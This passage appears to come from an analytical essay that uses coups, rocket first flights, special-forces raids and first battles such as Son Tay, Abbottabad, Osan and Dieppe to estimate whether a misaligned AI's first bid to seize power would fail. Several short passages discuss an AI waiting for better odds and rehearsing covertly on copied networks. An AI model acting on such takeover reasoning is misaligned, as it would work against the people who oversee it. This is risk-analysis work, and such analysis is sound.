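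A coup is also less novel than a rocket built from scratch. The 457 attempts took place in 94 countries, so at most 94 of them, about one in five, were their country's first in the period. Later plotters could study earlier attempts. allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* describes a run of attempts in late 2025 in which soldiers seized power in Madagascar and then Guinea-Bissau, and others tried and failed in Benin. Its title raises the possibility that the plotters were copying one another. Each group still had to deal with its own president, garrison and rival officers, and most had probably never attempted a coup before.

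Plotters also start with advantages. Powell and Thyne exclude foreign invasions, popular uprisings and rebel wars, which leaves people who already have rank or office and often command troops. Senior officers acting in the capital, in a country with earlier successful coups, are more likely to succeed than junior officers or outsiders, according to allAfrica's *Madagascar's Military Power Grab Shows Africa's Coup Problem Isn't Restricted*. The same article puts the success rate at 85% when nobody threatens force and below 40% when more than 1,000 people die. This doesn't show that gentler methods work better, because plotters have no need to fight when the army is united behind them and may have to when it splits.

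The 50% figure is therefore at most a loose guide to a misaligned AI's odds. A coup replaces the leaders of one state but keeps most of its institutions, and its leaders have human followers who know how to run them. An AI trying to take control from humanity would have a far larger aim and no earlier success to copy. It might also have abilities that human coup leaders lack, and coup statistics cannot measure their effect.

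### Remembered failures and attempts nobody makes

Days after SpaceX lost its first Falcon 1, Dwayne Day addressed the common belief that most new rockets fail on their first flight. *Our rockets always blow up* (Day, 2006) lists the first orbital attempt of each rocket family and counts 25 successes, two partial successes and 21 failures. Hill, himself a rocket scientist, admits in *First flight success isn't the whole story* (2006) that he had shared the belief and was surprised by the number of successes. A reference class assembled from memory will overstate how often first flights fail.

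But Day's list also needs correcting. Hill points out that more than a third of the successful rockets descended from missiles or other rockets whose makers had already been through their early failures. For instance, the Atlas B reached orbit on its first try, but its predecessor, the Atlas A missile, took three tries to fly successfully.

The record of coups may have the opposite bias, because people notice a change of ruler, while a small failed attempt in a place with few foreign reporters may leave little trace. Powell and Thyne could find no evidence for 171 of the events that earlier researchers had listed. Some of those were data-entry errors, but others may have been real coup attempts. Powell and Thyne tested for bias by region and period and found nothing statistically significant.

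The other selection problem is harder to fix because it concerns coups that were never attempted. Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours, partly because governments invent them to justify arrests. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, includes conspiracies. Its records from 1945 to early 2026 contain 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. Plotters succeeded in 54% of attempts, but the rate falls to 41% if conspiracies count as failures. Nobody knows how many other groups discussed a coup and decided against it.

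Rocket statistics have a similar gap. *Small Launchers 2025* (Kulu, 2025) tracks 216 small-rocket projects, far more than the new rockets in Slingshot's table. A project that runs out of money before launch never appears as a failed first flight. Others may appear years late. Rocket Lab planned to launch its Neutron rocket in 2024 and might not do so until 2027 (The Space Review, 2026). Companies also drop out after failing. ABL, which had raised over $500 million, lost its first rocket in 2023 and switched to missiles the next year. The failure rate among The Space Review's novices fell to 33% on their third launch, but partly because many of the weaker firms had gone by then.

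The rate also depends on how much risk people will accept. Spectrum carried instruments instead of a customer's satellite, and its maker's chief executive called the half-minute flight "a great success". A company that can afford to lose a rocket may launch one it would never put a crew on. Coup plotters risk prison, exile or death, and *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* argues that they would not act without some assurance of success.

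Suppose 200 groups consider a coup, and half have a 60% chance of succeeding while the other half have a 10% chance. If they all try, about 70 succeed, or 35%. If the groups with a 10% chance correctly judge their chances to be poor and don't try, the historical record shows 100 attempts and a success rate of about 60%, even though no group's chances have changed.

The real rate of about half therefore has two possible explanations. Plotters may know the odds and accept them, perhaps because they expect arrest if they wait. Or they may overestimate their chances and go ahead with many attempts they should have abandoned. Similarly, an AI that judged its chances accurately and was able to wait would make few hopeless attempts, and its first would be more likely to succeed than the average plan it had considered. An AI that misjudges its odds or cannot wait is more likely to make the bad first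 attempt that titotal predicts.

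## Rehearsal and the raids that worked first time

Some raids succeed on the first attempt, even when the defenders greatly outnumber the attackers. The best-known explanation comes from William McRaven, the US Navy SEAL officer who commanded the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden. He presented it in a 1993 master's thesis, *The Theory of Special Operations*, and then in a book, *Spec Ops*. Rehearsal is a large part of his theory, so the theory bears on whether a misaligned AI that could not rehearse openly would be at a serious disadvantage.

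### McRaven's theory

McRaven argues that a small force can win if it gains *relative superiority*, a decisive advantage over a larger or well-defended enemy. He considers this necessary for success but not a guarantee of it. He wants to explain victories that seem to contradict Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, who held that defence is stronger than attack and that an attacker's best answer is superior numbers. In 1940, for example, 69 German commandos arrived in gliders and defeated 650 Belgian soldiers in the fort of Eben Emael. The Germans gained relative superiority within five minutes, although the Belgians fought on for another day.

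Attackers can also gain relative superiority before the fighting starts. In 1942 the British rammed an old destroyer full of explosives into a dry dock at Saint-Nazaire, in occupied France. McRaven judges that the Germans could no longer stop the ship once it reached the outer harbour, two miles from the dock. Attackers are often in the most danger just before they gain relative superiority, because defences get tougher nearer the target.

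The attackers then have to keep their advantage until the mission is over. In 1943 Otto Skorzeny's men took custody of Benito Mussolini, the deposed Italian dictator, within four minutes of landing at his mountaintop prison, but they still had to get him to Rome. Raiders need their advantage for hours or perhaps a day, whereas an AI that wanted to control the world would need to keep it indefinitely, which McRaven's theory barely covers.

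McRaven names six principles that help a force gain relative superiority: simplicity, security (keeping the plan secret), repetition (rehearsing it many times), surprise, speed and purpose (every member understands the aim and is committed to it). *Why hostage rescues fail* (Bergen and Sterman, 2014) adds his rule of thumb for speed, which is to gain the upper hand in the first few minutes and finish in about half an hour. The principles are meant to limit what Clausewitz called *friction*, the many small accidents and difficulties that make real war harder than war on paper.

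McRaven drew the theory from eight cases that he chose himself, and Eagle Claw is not among them. Besides Eben Emael, Saint-Nazaire and the Mussolini rescue, the cases are an Italian attack on British ships at Alexandria (1941), a British midget-submarine attack on the battleship *Tirpitz* (1943), and the rescue missions at Cabanatuan in the Philippines (1945), Son Tay in North Vietnam (1970) and Entebbe in Uganda (1976). Sandboxx's *Spec Ops*, an article on the thesis, describes them as successful, although the Son Tay raiders freed nobody.

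Studying only successful raids can show what they had in common, but not whether failed raids had the same features. If most failed raiders also rehearsed hard and moved fast, the principles would be of little use to a planner. Some of the successes also didn't follow all the principles. The Objective Standard, a magazine, quotes McRaven's description of the Saint-Nazaire plan, which sent 257 commandos from eight units against 11 major targets. Most of the units first met in the final weeks of training. The plan was far from simple, but the raid put the dock out of use for the rest of the war. According to CNA (2020), a US research organization, the theory has attracted criticism and inspired several rival theories.

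### How often rescue raids succeed

A fairer test would count every attempt. Benjamin Schemmer's book *The Raid* does this for the Vietnam War, and P.O.W. Network's file *AIKEN, LARRY D* quotes its figures. Between 1966 and 1970 there were 91 operations to rescue prisoners in South Vietnam, Cambodia and Laos. Twenty of them succeeded (22%), freeing 318 South Vietnamese soldiers and 60 civilians. Of the 45 raids to free Americans, only one succeeded. It recovered Larry Aiken, who died 15 days later of wounds his captors had inflicted just before the raid. By 1973 the total had reached 119 missions, and Aiken was still the only American rescued.

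Recent rescuers have done much better. In *A grim choice*, written for The Hill in December 2014, Brian Jenkins of the RAND Corporation counts 20 rescue attempts since 2001 by American, British and other forces. Fifteen of them (75%) rescued at least some of the hostages. The rescuers brought out 30 people, and nine died during the attempts. Jenkins puts a hostage's chance of being killed in a rescue at about 25%, compared with more than 60% for a hostage who is neither ransomed nor rescued.

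The two success rates don't measure quite the same thing. Jenkins counts a raid as a success if it freed anyone. By that standard, a raid in Yemen in November 2014 succeeded because it freed eight hostages, even though Luke Somers, the American journalist the raiders were looking for, was no longer there. Part of the improvement may still be real. The Hoover Institution partly credits the creation of US Special Operations Command in 1987, which solved coordination problems between the armed services. The reviewers of Eagle Claw had asked for a standing force for similar reasons.

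The Combating Terrorism Center's *Held Hostage* (2015) has a much larger dataset, covering 1,485 kidnapped Westerners, but it can't settle the matter. It counts people rather than operations, and in some of its "rescues" troops came across the hostages by chance while doing something else. Neither Schemmer's figures nor Jenkins's show how long each force had rehearsed, so the evidence about rehearsal comes from individual raids.

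### What rehearsal did at Son Tay

In 1970 American planners set out to free prisoners from Son Tay, a camp 23 miles west of Hanoi. They believed 12,000 North Vietnamese troops were within a few miles of the camp. *The Son Tay Raid* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1995) describes the preparations in enough detail to show what rehearsal can do.

Rehearsal taught the crews to use their equipment together. The plan required C-130 transport aircraft to guide helicopters through mountains at night. A C-130 normally cruised at about 250 knots at low level, far too fast for the helicopters, so the C-130 crews had to fly at 105 knots, barely above stalling speed. The helicopters flew close behind in their slipstream, near their own top speed. The accompanying attack planes had to weave from side to side to avoid overtaking the others. All these aircraft worked well separately, but that didn't show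 whether they could fly in one formation. The crews practised for more than 1,000 hours.

Full rehearsal can also reveal dependencies missing from the plan, such as two teams needing the same doorway at the same time, and it replaces guessed timings with measured ones. The ground force practised entering and leaving a replica of the camp 170 times. The planners expected to need about 25 minutes at the camp, and the actual raid took 28.

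The raiders also practised contingency plans extensively, according to Oettinger's essay on the raid. The Joint Contingency Task Force, the unit formed for the operation, had a training plan with three phases: assembly and preliminary training, practice in each crew's and soldier's speciality, and practice of the whole mission together, including emergency procedures. The last full rehearsal, on 6 October, used live ammunition, and the Eagle Claw force never held an equivalent one.

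The preparation proved useful on the night of 20 November, because a good deal went wrong. An unidentified aircraft scattered the formation over Laos, but the helicopters regrouped. A warning light in the leading large helicopter indicated a transmission failure, but the pilot knew such lights were unreliable and carried on. The trees inside the camp were twice as tall as expected, and the helicopter assigned to land there cut through the branches and came down so hard that it threw out a gunner.

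The most serious mistake was landing the helicopter carrying the assault commander, Colonel Arthur Simons, at a similar-looking compound 450 metres from the camp. His 22 men got into a gunfight there, while his deputy on the ground, Lieutenant Colonel Elliott Sydnor, switched the rest of the force to an alternate plan. Simons's men then reboarded and flew to the camp. The raiders suffered a broken ankle and a minor thigh wound.

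The raiders found no prisoners at Son Tay. The North Vietnamese had moved them in July, before the raiders began training on 20 August. Barnett (2015) dates the move to mid-July, just when the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved the concept for the raid. The training plan stated that intelligence sources had confirmed the presence of Americans at Son Tay, so all 170 practice assaults were based on the same false belief, and more practice would not have corrected it.

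In October the planners told Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, that they had a "ninety-five to ninety-seven percent assurance of success". If 96% was a fair estimate of their chance of carrying out the raid, but the chance that the prisoners were in the camp was only 50%, the true chance of success was the product, 48%. Perfect execution would have raised it to 50%, while good evidence that the prisoners were still there would have doubled it.

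The planners had some warning that the camp might be empty. Photographs from early October showed no sign of occupants, and weeds were growing where prisoners would have walked. Later photographs showed more activity. Days before the launch, a usually reliable source in Hanoi reported that the prisoners had gone, but according to another report "someone" was in the camp. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and Nixon judged the raid worth the risk. With better reasoning about this evidence, they might have been less confident, but they still couldn't have known for certain whether the cells were empty.

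Some writers still call the raid a success because of benefits it was not planned to produce. The Simons Center (2023), a US Army education foundation, considers it highly successful tactically and strategically because it showed that American forces could strike deep inside North Vietnam. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Rescue Attempt* says that the North Vietnamese afterwards gathered their prisoners in fewer places, where the prisoners could organize and talk to one another more easily.

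Schemmer calls Son Tay the war's 71st "dry hole", which matches the 71 failures in his count of 91. Rescuers in that war seem to have failed mainly because they went to the wrong place or went too late. Bergen and Sterman describe the same problem in a July 2014 raid, when American commandos flew deep into Islamic State territory to free the journalist James Foley and other hostages. The commandos killed some militants, but the captors had recently moved the hostages.

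### Entebbe, with a week at most

The rescuers at Entebbe had at most a week to prepare. Hijackers seized an airliner on 27 June 1976 and held the hostages at Entebbe airport in Uganda, and Israeli commandos attacked on 4 July. Bergen and Sterman recount that the commandos flew for more than seven hours, a distance that made a rescue seem almost unthinkable. They wore Ugandan uniforms, and the leading team drove the kind of Mercedes that Ugandan generals used. They secured the hostages within a few minutes of the first landing. They freed 102, but three hostages and the assault leader, Jonathan Netanyahu, died.

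Months of practice are therefore not always necessary. A trained unit already knows how to shoot, enter buildings and work together, and has to learn only what is new about the target. The short interval before the Entebbe raid also gave the hijackers less time to move the hostages or learn of the plan. But McRaven's cases don't include hurried rescues that failed, so they can't be used to estimate how often a week is enough.

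### The fence that stood in for a wall

In May 2011 US Navy SEALs raided a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and killed Osama bin Laden. *The Abbottabad raid and the theory of special operations* (Wirtz, 2021) traces the influence of McRaven's thesis on the operation. The SEALs had practised on mock compounds in North Carolina and Nevada. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *'No Easy Day'*, they also went through the plan in front of McRaven and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs about two weeks before the raid.

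The first helicopter to arrive lost lift over the courtyard and crash-landed. A hovering helicopter pushes air downwards and can sink if its rotor starts to work in its own turbulent downwash. Pilots call this *settling with power*. According to Time's *The Last Days of Osama bin Laden*, the practice site had a chain-link fence where the real compound had concrete walls. In a passage from Sean Naylor's book *Relentless Strike*, quoted by the military news site SOFREP, a SEAL explains that air escaped through the fence in practice, but the solid walls sent it back up into the rotor.

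The fence may not have been the only cause, since Time also mentions the weight of the helicopter's stealth equipment and the unexpectedly hot night. AVweb's *Bin Laden Raid* suggests instead that the tail rotor hit the wall because a windshield coating made it hard to see. In AVweb's *Bin Laden Mission*, the journalist Peter Bergen calls the mismatched wall "the biggest problem", while the author Chuck Pfarrer claims that the team landed on the roof as planned. Bergen's version has much more support, but it doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

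If the fence did mislead the crews, repetition alone would not have exposed the problem. Each smooth practice landing would have made them more confident in a manoeuvre that was safe only at the practice site. According to Nellis Air Force Base, the planners picked the Nevada site because its elevation and ground conditions resembled those in Pakistan, so they had thought about realism. But they built both mock-ups in a hurry and did not reproduce the walls. Unlike the Son Tay planners, they already had the information they needed, because they knew the compound had walls. An expert who asked how the walls would affect the airflow might have predicted the trouble. A computer simulation has the same weakness as a mock-up if its designer leaves out something that turns out to matter.

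Training did help the raiders recover. The pilot buried the helicopter's nose in the dirt, which prevented a worse crash, and the SEALs carried on. The mission was in doubt for about a minute, according to a New Yorker account summarized by WYSO (2011), a public radio station. The planners had also sent the force without confirmation that bin Laden was there. They took a risk similar to the one at Son Tay, and bin Laden turned out to be there.

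### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, American forces flew into Caracas, seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and took him to a warship. The operation, Absolute Resolve, was much bigger than McRaven's typical raid. Breaking Defense's *150 aircraft, cyber effects and ‘overwhelming force’* (2026) reports that it used more than 150 aircraft and quotes General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, saying that the failure of one component would have endangered the whole mission.

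If Caine's remark is literally true, the plan had many steps and almost no margin, so each step had to be very reliable. Defense One's *How ‘Absolute Resolve’ harnessed 150 aircraft and more* (2026) attributes the coordination to months of intense rehearsal. Fortune (2026) quotes Caine on the aim: "Not to get it right, but to ensure we cannot get it wrong." The Washington Examiner's *‘Razin’ Caine spills details on Maduro capture in Venezuela attack* reports that the force was ready by early December and then waited about a month, partly for the weather. The Eagle Claw planners were under pressure to act before summer and had much less freedom to wait.

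Army commandos practised in Kentucky on a full-scale replica of Maduro's compound, where they blew open steel doors faster and faster. LEX 18's *U.S. Special Ops built replica of Maduro's compound in Kentucky* summarizes the New York Times report on this training. The commandos also carried blowtorches in case Maduro shut himself in a safe room. President Donald Trump said they reached him before he could close it, according to Kinnard and Price of the Associated Press.

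The rehearsals were useful only if Maduro was at the compound they had prepared for. He moved between six and eight locations, and American intelligence often didn't learn which one until late in the evening, so the commanders required confirmation that he was there. Dawn's *Mock house, CIA source and Special Forces* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says a small CIA team had been in Venezuela since August. Axios' *How the operation to take out Venezuela's Maduro unfolded* (2026) adds that the team spent months tracking his locations and habits. At Son Tay, the planners had depended mainly on photographs and contradictory reports.

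Axios reports that no American died and a few were wounded. *Venezuela’s military buries soldiers killed in Maduro operation* (Garcia Cano, 2026) reports that dozens of Venezuelan soldiers died. Most of the public information about the preparations comes from officials who had just won and had a strong motive to praise them, and no inquiry like the one into Eagle Claw has tested their account. The attackers also had an enormous advantage in aircraft and technology, so rehearsal alone doesn't explain the success.

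### What rehearsal costs

Secrecy made rehearsal difficult even with the US government's resources. The Son Tay raiders practised at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida on a camp made of timber and cloth. They rolled up the cloth and covered the post holes whenever a Soviet reconnaissance satellite passed overhead. The training plan required uniforms without identifying insignia and listed ordinary exercises on the base that could serve as cover. In the last days before the raid, only a few of the men knew where they were going.

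A misaligned AI might practise on a copy of a computer network without attracting much attention, but it would need real people to rehearse realistically how soldiers, officials and the public would respond, and those people might notice.

Rehearsal also takes time, and information about the target goes out of date. Suppose captors have a 5% chance each week of moving their prisoners, and a rescue force that attacks at once has a 60% chance of succeeding if the prisoners are there. Twelve weeks of practice might raise that 60% to 95%, but the prisoners would have only a 54% chance of still being in the camp (0.95^12), so the overall chance of success would fall to about 51%. If two weeks of practice raised the 60% to 80%, the overall chance would be about 72%. The best preparation time therefore depends on how quickly the target changes. A dry dock doesn't move, so a force attacking one can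 practise for longer.

In 1967 an escaped prisoner reported two Viet Cong camps that held Americans. Commanders doubted him at first and took time to check. When the raiders arrived, they freed 21 South Vietnamese prisoners from one camp and found the other empty. The freed men said the Americans had left about 30 days earlier, after the escapee first reported the camps.

Attackers can also lose the element of surprise after a failed attempt. Bergen and Sterman argue that press coverage of the November 2014 raid that missed Luke Somers prepared his captors for another. Less than two weeks later, SEALs approached the compound where he was then held. Either a guard noticed them about 100 yards away or a dog barked, and the captors fatally wounded Somers and another hostage before the rescuers could reach them.

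Even a faithful replica of the target doesn't include the enemy. Soldiers can play the defenders, but they know roughly what is coming and don't have the real defenders' weapons, orders or fears. The Allied troops who landed at Dieppe, in occupied France, in August 1942 had also rehearsed their landing, but the raid failed.

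## First battles and first landings against a live opponent

Real defenders try to make an attack fail. They conceal their strength, so an attacker usually knows less about them than an engineer knows about an engine. They change their plans when they see what the attacker is doing. They also exploit errors that do no harm in a peacetime exercise, such as scattered units or the wrong ammunition. An army can repeat such an error for years without noticing, because nobody in the exercise has a strong reason to exploit it.

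If this matters much, armies should do worse in the first battle of a war than in later ones.

### The US Army's record

*America's First Battles*, edited by Heller and Stofft, collects essays by military historians on the first significant battle or campaign of nine American wars. It covers ten battles because it includes two from the Second World War, one against Japan and one against Germany. The book counts five defeats, and *America's Disastrous First Battles* (Demers, 2009), a paper written at the US Army Sergeants Major Academy, repeats that count.

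| War | First battle | Result for the US Army |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Long Island, 1776 | Defeat |
| 1812 | Queenston, 1812 | Defeat |
| Mexico | Rio Grande, 1846 | Victory |
| Civil War | Bull Run, 1861 | Defeat |
| Spain | San Juan, 1898 | Costly victory |
| First World War | Cantigny, 1918 | Costly victory |
| Second World War, Pacific | Buna, 1942–43 | Costly victory |
| Second World War, Africa | Kasserine, 1943 | Defeat |
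| Korea | Osan and the Naktong, 1950 | Defeat |
| Vietnam | Ia Drang, 1965 | Costly victory |

In the concluding essay, the historian John Shy blames unpractised commanders and staffs even more than raw troops. Peacetime armies drill their soldiers, but they rarely let generals command large formations in realistic conditions, make mistakes and learn from them.

Queenston fits that explanation. According to Demers, the American force was six times larger than its opponent. The plan called for a simultaneous second attack near Fort George, but the commander assigned to lead it refused to take part because he disliked the plan and serving under a militia officer. The New York militia then refused to cross into Canada to support the main assault, saying they had no obligation to fight on foreign soil.

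At Kasserine, in Tunisia, the U.S. Army was trying out specialized vehicles called tank destroyers as a new way to stop tanks. Neither the equipment nor the training was good enough, and German armour overwhelmed the tank destroyers. The 1st Armored Division had practised mainly in small units, which improved cooperation between tanks and artillery, but not between tanks and infantry or between ground troops and aircraft. Commanders spread their units out and reacted slowly. They were also overconfident, because American troops had done well in a short campaign against the French in Morocco three months earlier.

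Demers offers Cantigny as a counterexample. The Americans joined the First World War late, and before the battle their commanders adjusted their tactics to what the Allied and German armies had already learned. An army can therefore learn some of the lessons of a first battle from earlier battles fought by others.

Ten battles is a small sample, and five defeats would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%. The count also depends on what qualifies as a first battle. If the landings in Morocco counted, for instance, the Army's war in Africa would have begun with a victory. A 50% failure rate is evidence of a first-battle problem only if later battles went better. They probably did, since the United States was on the winning side in most of these wars, but by then its armies were usually larger and better supplied as well as more experienced.

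### Task Force Smith

North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950. Six days later, the US Army began flying part of an infantry battalion from Japan under Lieutenant Colonel Charles Smith, with orders to delay the advance. Appleman's *American Ground Forces Enter the Battle*, part of the Army's official history of the war, describes in detail their first fight, near the town of Osan on 5 July. Smith had 540 men, including the gunners who joined him on the way. About one in six of the infantry had been in combat before.

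The Americans knew they might meet tanks. A general in Korea had told Smith that he needed men "who won't run when they see tanks". But the force had only six of the 18 anti-tank artillery shells stocked at the port in Japan, and there were no anti-tank mines in Korea. Few people seem to have worried. When someone asked what would happen if tanks reached the artillery, the infantry replied, "Don't worry, they will never get back to you." One artilleryman recalled that everyone expected the North Koreans to turn back once they realized they were fighting Americans.

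The first of 33 tanks approached at about eight in the morning. Ordinary explosive shells burst among them but did not stop them. Lieutenant Ollie Connor fired 22 rockets from about 15 yards at the backs of the tanks, where the armour was thinnest, with little or no effect. Smith later said the rockets had deteriorated with age. The howitzer with the six special shells probably stopped the first two tanks, but it soon ran out of those shells, and the third tank destroyed it.

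The rest of the tanks drove through the infantry and past the other howitzers, cutting the telephone line between the infantry and the artillery. Rain had soaked the radios, and by about 11 the two groups could no longer talk to each other. The Americans had destroyed or immobilized four tanks.

Then a column of trucks and marching infantry about six miles long appeared. Smith's men stopped every frontal attack, but the North Koreans worked their way around both sides. At about 2:30 p.m., with ammunition running out, Smith decided to withdraw. One platoon never got the order. The force left behind its heavy weapons, its dead and at least 25 men too badly wounded to walk, and it suffered its worst losses on the way out. Smith assumed the tanks had wrecked his artillery, but when he went to look, he found every gun at the main position working and only two men wounded.

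The U.S. Indo-Pacific Command puts the American losses at 60 dead, 21 wounded and 82 captured, and estimates that the battle delayed the North Koreans by about seven hours.

Several of these failures were avoidable. The Army could have tested its old rockets, and Smith's artillery commander thought a few well-placed mines would have stopped the whole column. *Task Force Smith*, a US Army monograph, blames senior leaders for failing to understand and use existing doctrine. But 540 veterans with the same weapons would probably also have lost to 33 tanks and two regiments. The battle shows how peacetime habits can fail against a real enemy, though it is weaker evidence of how much they affected the result.

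### One side's defeat is the other side's victory

The North Koreans made mistakes at Osan too. Their tanks advanced with little caution, their infantry made no strong attack on the American flanks, and they did not pursue the survivors. According to Appleman, a senior North Korean officer said later that he had not expected the United States to enter the war. They won despite these errors because they had far more men and tanks.

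Bull Run was the first major battle for both the Union army and the Confederate army that defeated it. If every battle has a winner and a loser, and both sides are new to the war, half of the armies lose their first battle, however well they fight. A list of one army's first battles therefore can't show that armies generally lose their first battles. Rocket launches are different because a failed launch isn't a win for an opposing side.

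The same would be true of a misaligned AI's bid for power. The people resisting it would also be using untried plans against an unfamiliar kind of opponent, and their inexperience might help the AI as much as its own hurt it.

Some attackers have won their first battle easily. On 5 June 1967, Israeli aircraft attacked Egypt's airfields and destroyed most of its air force on the ground. The Israelis had prepared the strike for years and chose when to launch it. In the 1991 Gulf War, a US-led coalition spent more than five months assembling and training in the region before its air campaign began. Its ground offensive then drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in about 100 hours. Most of the American soldiers had never been in combat, whereas Iraq had recently fought Iran for eight years, but the coalition had much better aircraft, sensors and tanks.

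An attacker that has time to prepare and chooses the date can still fail. Russia had both advantages, and a much larger army, when it invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. On the first day, Russian helicopters landed airborne troops at Hostomel airfield, just outside Kyiv, so that transport aircraft could bring in reinforcements. Ukrainian troops counterattacked and shelled the runway, and the reinforcements could not land. The armoured columns heading for the capital stalled on the roads to the north, where they ran short of fuel and came under repeated attack. By early April the Russians had withdrawn from the area.

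Russia's invasion plan assumed that Ukraine's leaders would flee or give up and that most people would not resist. Secrecy made matters worse, because many Russian soldiers learned that they were going to war only shortly before they crossed the border. The decisive unknown was how strongly millions of people would react, which planners could not learn from photographs of targets. Many Western officials also expected Kyiv to fall within days, so the mistake cannot be explained only by a dictator believing his own propaganda. Russia's planners could still have allowed for being wrong, but their columns were badly prepared for a long fight.

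### The first ten missions

The US Air Force has tried to give its crews something like a first battle in training through an exercise called Red Flag, which began on 29 November 1975 (Boyne 2000, *Red Flag*). Crews fly against an imitation enemy whose missiles exist only in a computer. The usual justification is that the first ten missions are the most dangerous. *Red Flag*, an article in *In Flight USA*, quotes an earlier statement that a pilot's chance of survival "went up dramatically" after ten missions. Nellis Air Force Base, which hosts the exercise, traces this idea to an Air Force study prompted by the loss of 1,737 aircraft in the Vietnam War.

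The published evidence for the number ten is weaker than these statements suggest. Millikam and Frick (1970), in *Analysis of Air-to-Air Combat Data and the Effect of Pilot Learning*, reviewed the data for the Air Force during the war. They relied mainly on H. Weiss, an analyst who had calculated a fighter pilot's risk of death in his first decisive combat, his second, and so on. The risk fell steeply at first and levelled off at about 2% after ten.

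But a "decisive combat" is a fight in which the pilot either dies or shoots somebody down, so ten of them could take far more than ten missions. The figures came from German, French and American pilots of the First World War and one German unit of the Second. For Vietnam, nobody had published each pilot's earlier combat history. Ground fire caused more than 83% of the Air Force's combat losses there, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, so fighter combat was a small part of the danger.

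There is a deeper problem, which is that risk can fall with experience even if nobody learns anything. Suppose 80% of new pilots have a 50% chance of dying in each decisive combat, the other 20% have a 2% chance, and neither group ever improves. The average risk in the first combat is then

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.404

or about 40%. The weaker pilots die quickly, so most of those who reach a fifth combat are strong ones, and the average risk there is about 12%. By the tenth it is about 2%.

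Weiss thought the early deaths of weaker pilots explained his figures better than learning did, because the fall was too steep for learning to account for. Millikam and Frick suspected that both effects were present, and said the American record in Korea could not separate them either. The ratio of enemy aircraft shot down to American aircraft lost there rose from about three to one in the second half of 1951 to about 33 to one in the last spring of the war. Millikam and Frick called the evidence inconclusive and suggested controlled simulation, in which a pilot who "dies" can fight again. If the cause is that weaker pilots die early, ten practice missions will save few lives, and the Air Force would do better to identify those pilots beforehand.

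The evidence for realistic training is better than the evidence for the number ten. After a poor start in Vietnam, the US Navy opened its Top Gun school in 1969 to teach close combat against aircraft unlike its own. Its ratio of kills to losses then rose sharply, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, though the comparison is rough because there were few air battles between 1968 and 1972. Torch's *Findings in the Project Red Baron Report* summarizes the Air Force's inquiry into its air battles, which found that crews who were shot down had rarely seen the attacking aircraft and that few had ever practised against anything like it.

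### Gallipoli

In 1915 the British and French wanted to open the Dardanelles, the narrow strait that leads to Constantinople, the Ottoman capital, and eventually to Russia. They tried with ships alone on 18 March and lost three battleships to mines. They then decided to land an army on the Gallipoli peninsula to capture the guns and forts from behind. Because of the naval attack, the Ottomans knew where the danger was, and their commander, the German general Otto Liman von Sanders, had about a month to move troops and prepare the beaches.

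The landings began on 25 April. British troops went ashore at five beaches around Cape Helles, at the tip of the peninsula, and Australians and New Zealanders landed farther north. Their maps were poor, and they knew little about the steep ground behind the beaches or where the defenders were. The results varied widely from beach to beach. At two of the Helles beaches, machine guns and barbed wire caught the troops at the water's edge and killed or wounded hundreds of men. At another, about 2,000 men landed without opposition, waited for orders and withdrew the next day. The British had hoped to take the hill of Achi Baba, some six miles inland, on the first day, but they never took it.

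A second landing, at Suvla Bay in August, met only a small defending force, but the Allied commanders delayed, which gave the Ottomans time to bring up reinforcements. The Allies had three months of experience on the peninsula by then, but many of the troops and senior officers at Suvla were new to it. Estimates of the Allied dead over the whole campaign range from about 44,000 to 57,000.

The one great success of the Gallipoli campaign was the evacuation, which was also novel and complex. The Allies had to remove tens of thousands of men from positions close to the Ottoman trenches without being noticed. Charles Monro, the general who recommended leaving, had expected to lose 30 to 40% of the force, but the troops slipped away at night in December and January with hardly any casualties.

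### Dieppe

On 19 August 1942 the Allies made their first major landing of the war in Europe, at the French port of Dieppe. *Dieppe All Over Again* (Høiback, 2014) quotes the stated aims, which included destroying defences and power stations, capturing prisoners and taking away German invasion barges. The force was to leave the same day. It consisted of about 5,000 Canadians, 1,000 British troops and 50 American Rangers, with 237 ships and landing craft.

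*The Raid on Dieppe, 19 August 1942* explains that four of the five planned assaults were to land on the flanks at 4:50 a.m., while it was still dark enough to make aiming difficult. The main attack, straight at the town, would follow half an hour later. Charles Stacey, the Canadian Army's official historian, points out in *Dieppe* that nobody could expect it to surprise the Germans by then.

The main attack also had very little fire support. The planners had cancelled a heavy bombing raid, partly because night bombers could not reliably hit the seafront and partly because rubble might block the tanks. They never asked for a battleship because they knew the Admiralty would not risk one in the Channel. That left four destroyers and some light aircraft. Stacey blames the planning process. So many headquarters were involved that no single person was responsible for noticing that the heavy bombardment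 had been cancelled and not replaced.

Poor intelligence only partly explains the failure at Dieppe. British intelligence expected a single second-rate battalion, while the German division there later described its force as a regiment with artillery. But the Germans captured a copy of the plan and concluded that the Allies knew the defences fairly well and had still brought too few heavy weapons.

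Høiback calls the attackers' first dress rehearsal, Yukon, a "complete fiasco" in which the navy had trouble landing troops in the dark. A second rehearsal went better. Bad weather then forced the planners to cancel the raid in July, but they revived it for August. The rehearsals exposed problems with boats and navigation, but they could not show how troops would fare under German fire on an open beach.

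Of the 4,963 Canadians who set out for Dieppe, 3,367 (68%) became casualties, including 907 dead and 1,946 captured. The German army had 121 men killed and 201 wounded. Henry calculates in *The Planning, Intelligence, Execution and Aftermath of the Dieppe Raid* (1996) that the raid had the highest casualties, in proportion to the forces involved, of any Western Allied operation in the war. The air force lost 106 aircraft and claimed to have destroyed 91 German ones, but German documents later showed that it had destroyed 48.

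One part of the raid worked. No. 4 Commando, a small and well-trained British unit, landed on the western flank, destroyed the six guns of a coastal battery and got away. Stacey accepts that Canadian troops with combat experience might have done better in places, but he doubts they could have carried out this plan successfully.

### Did Dieppe make Normandy possible?

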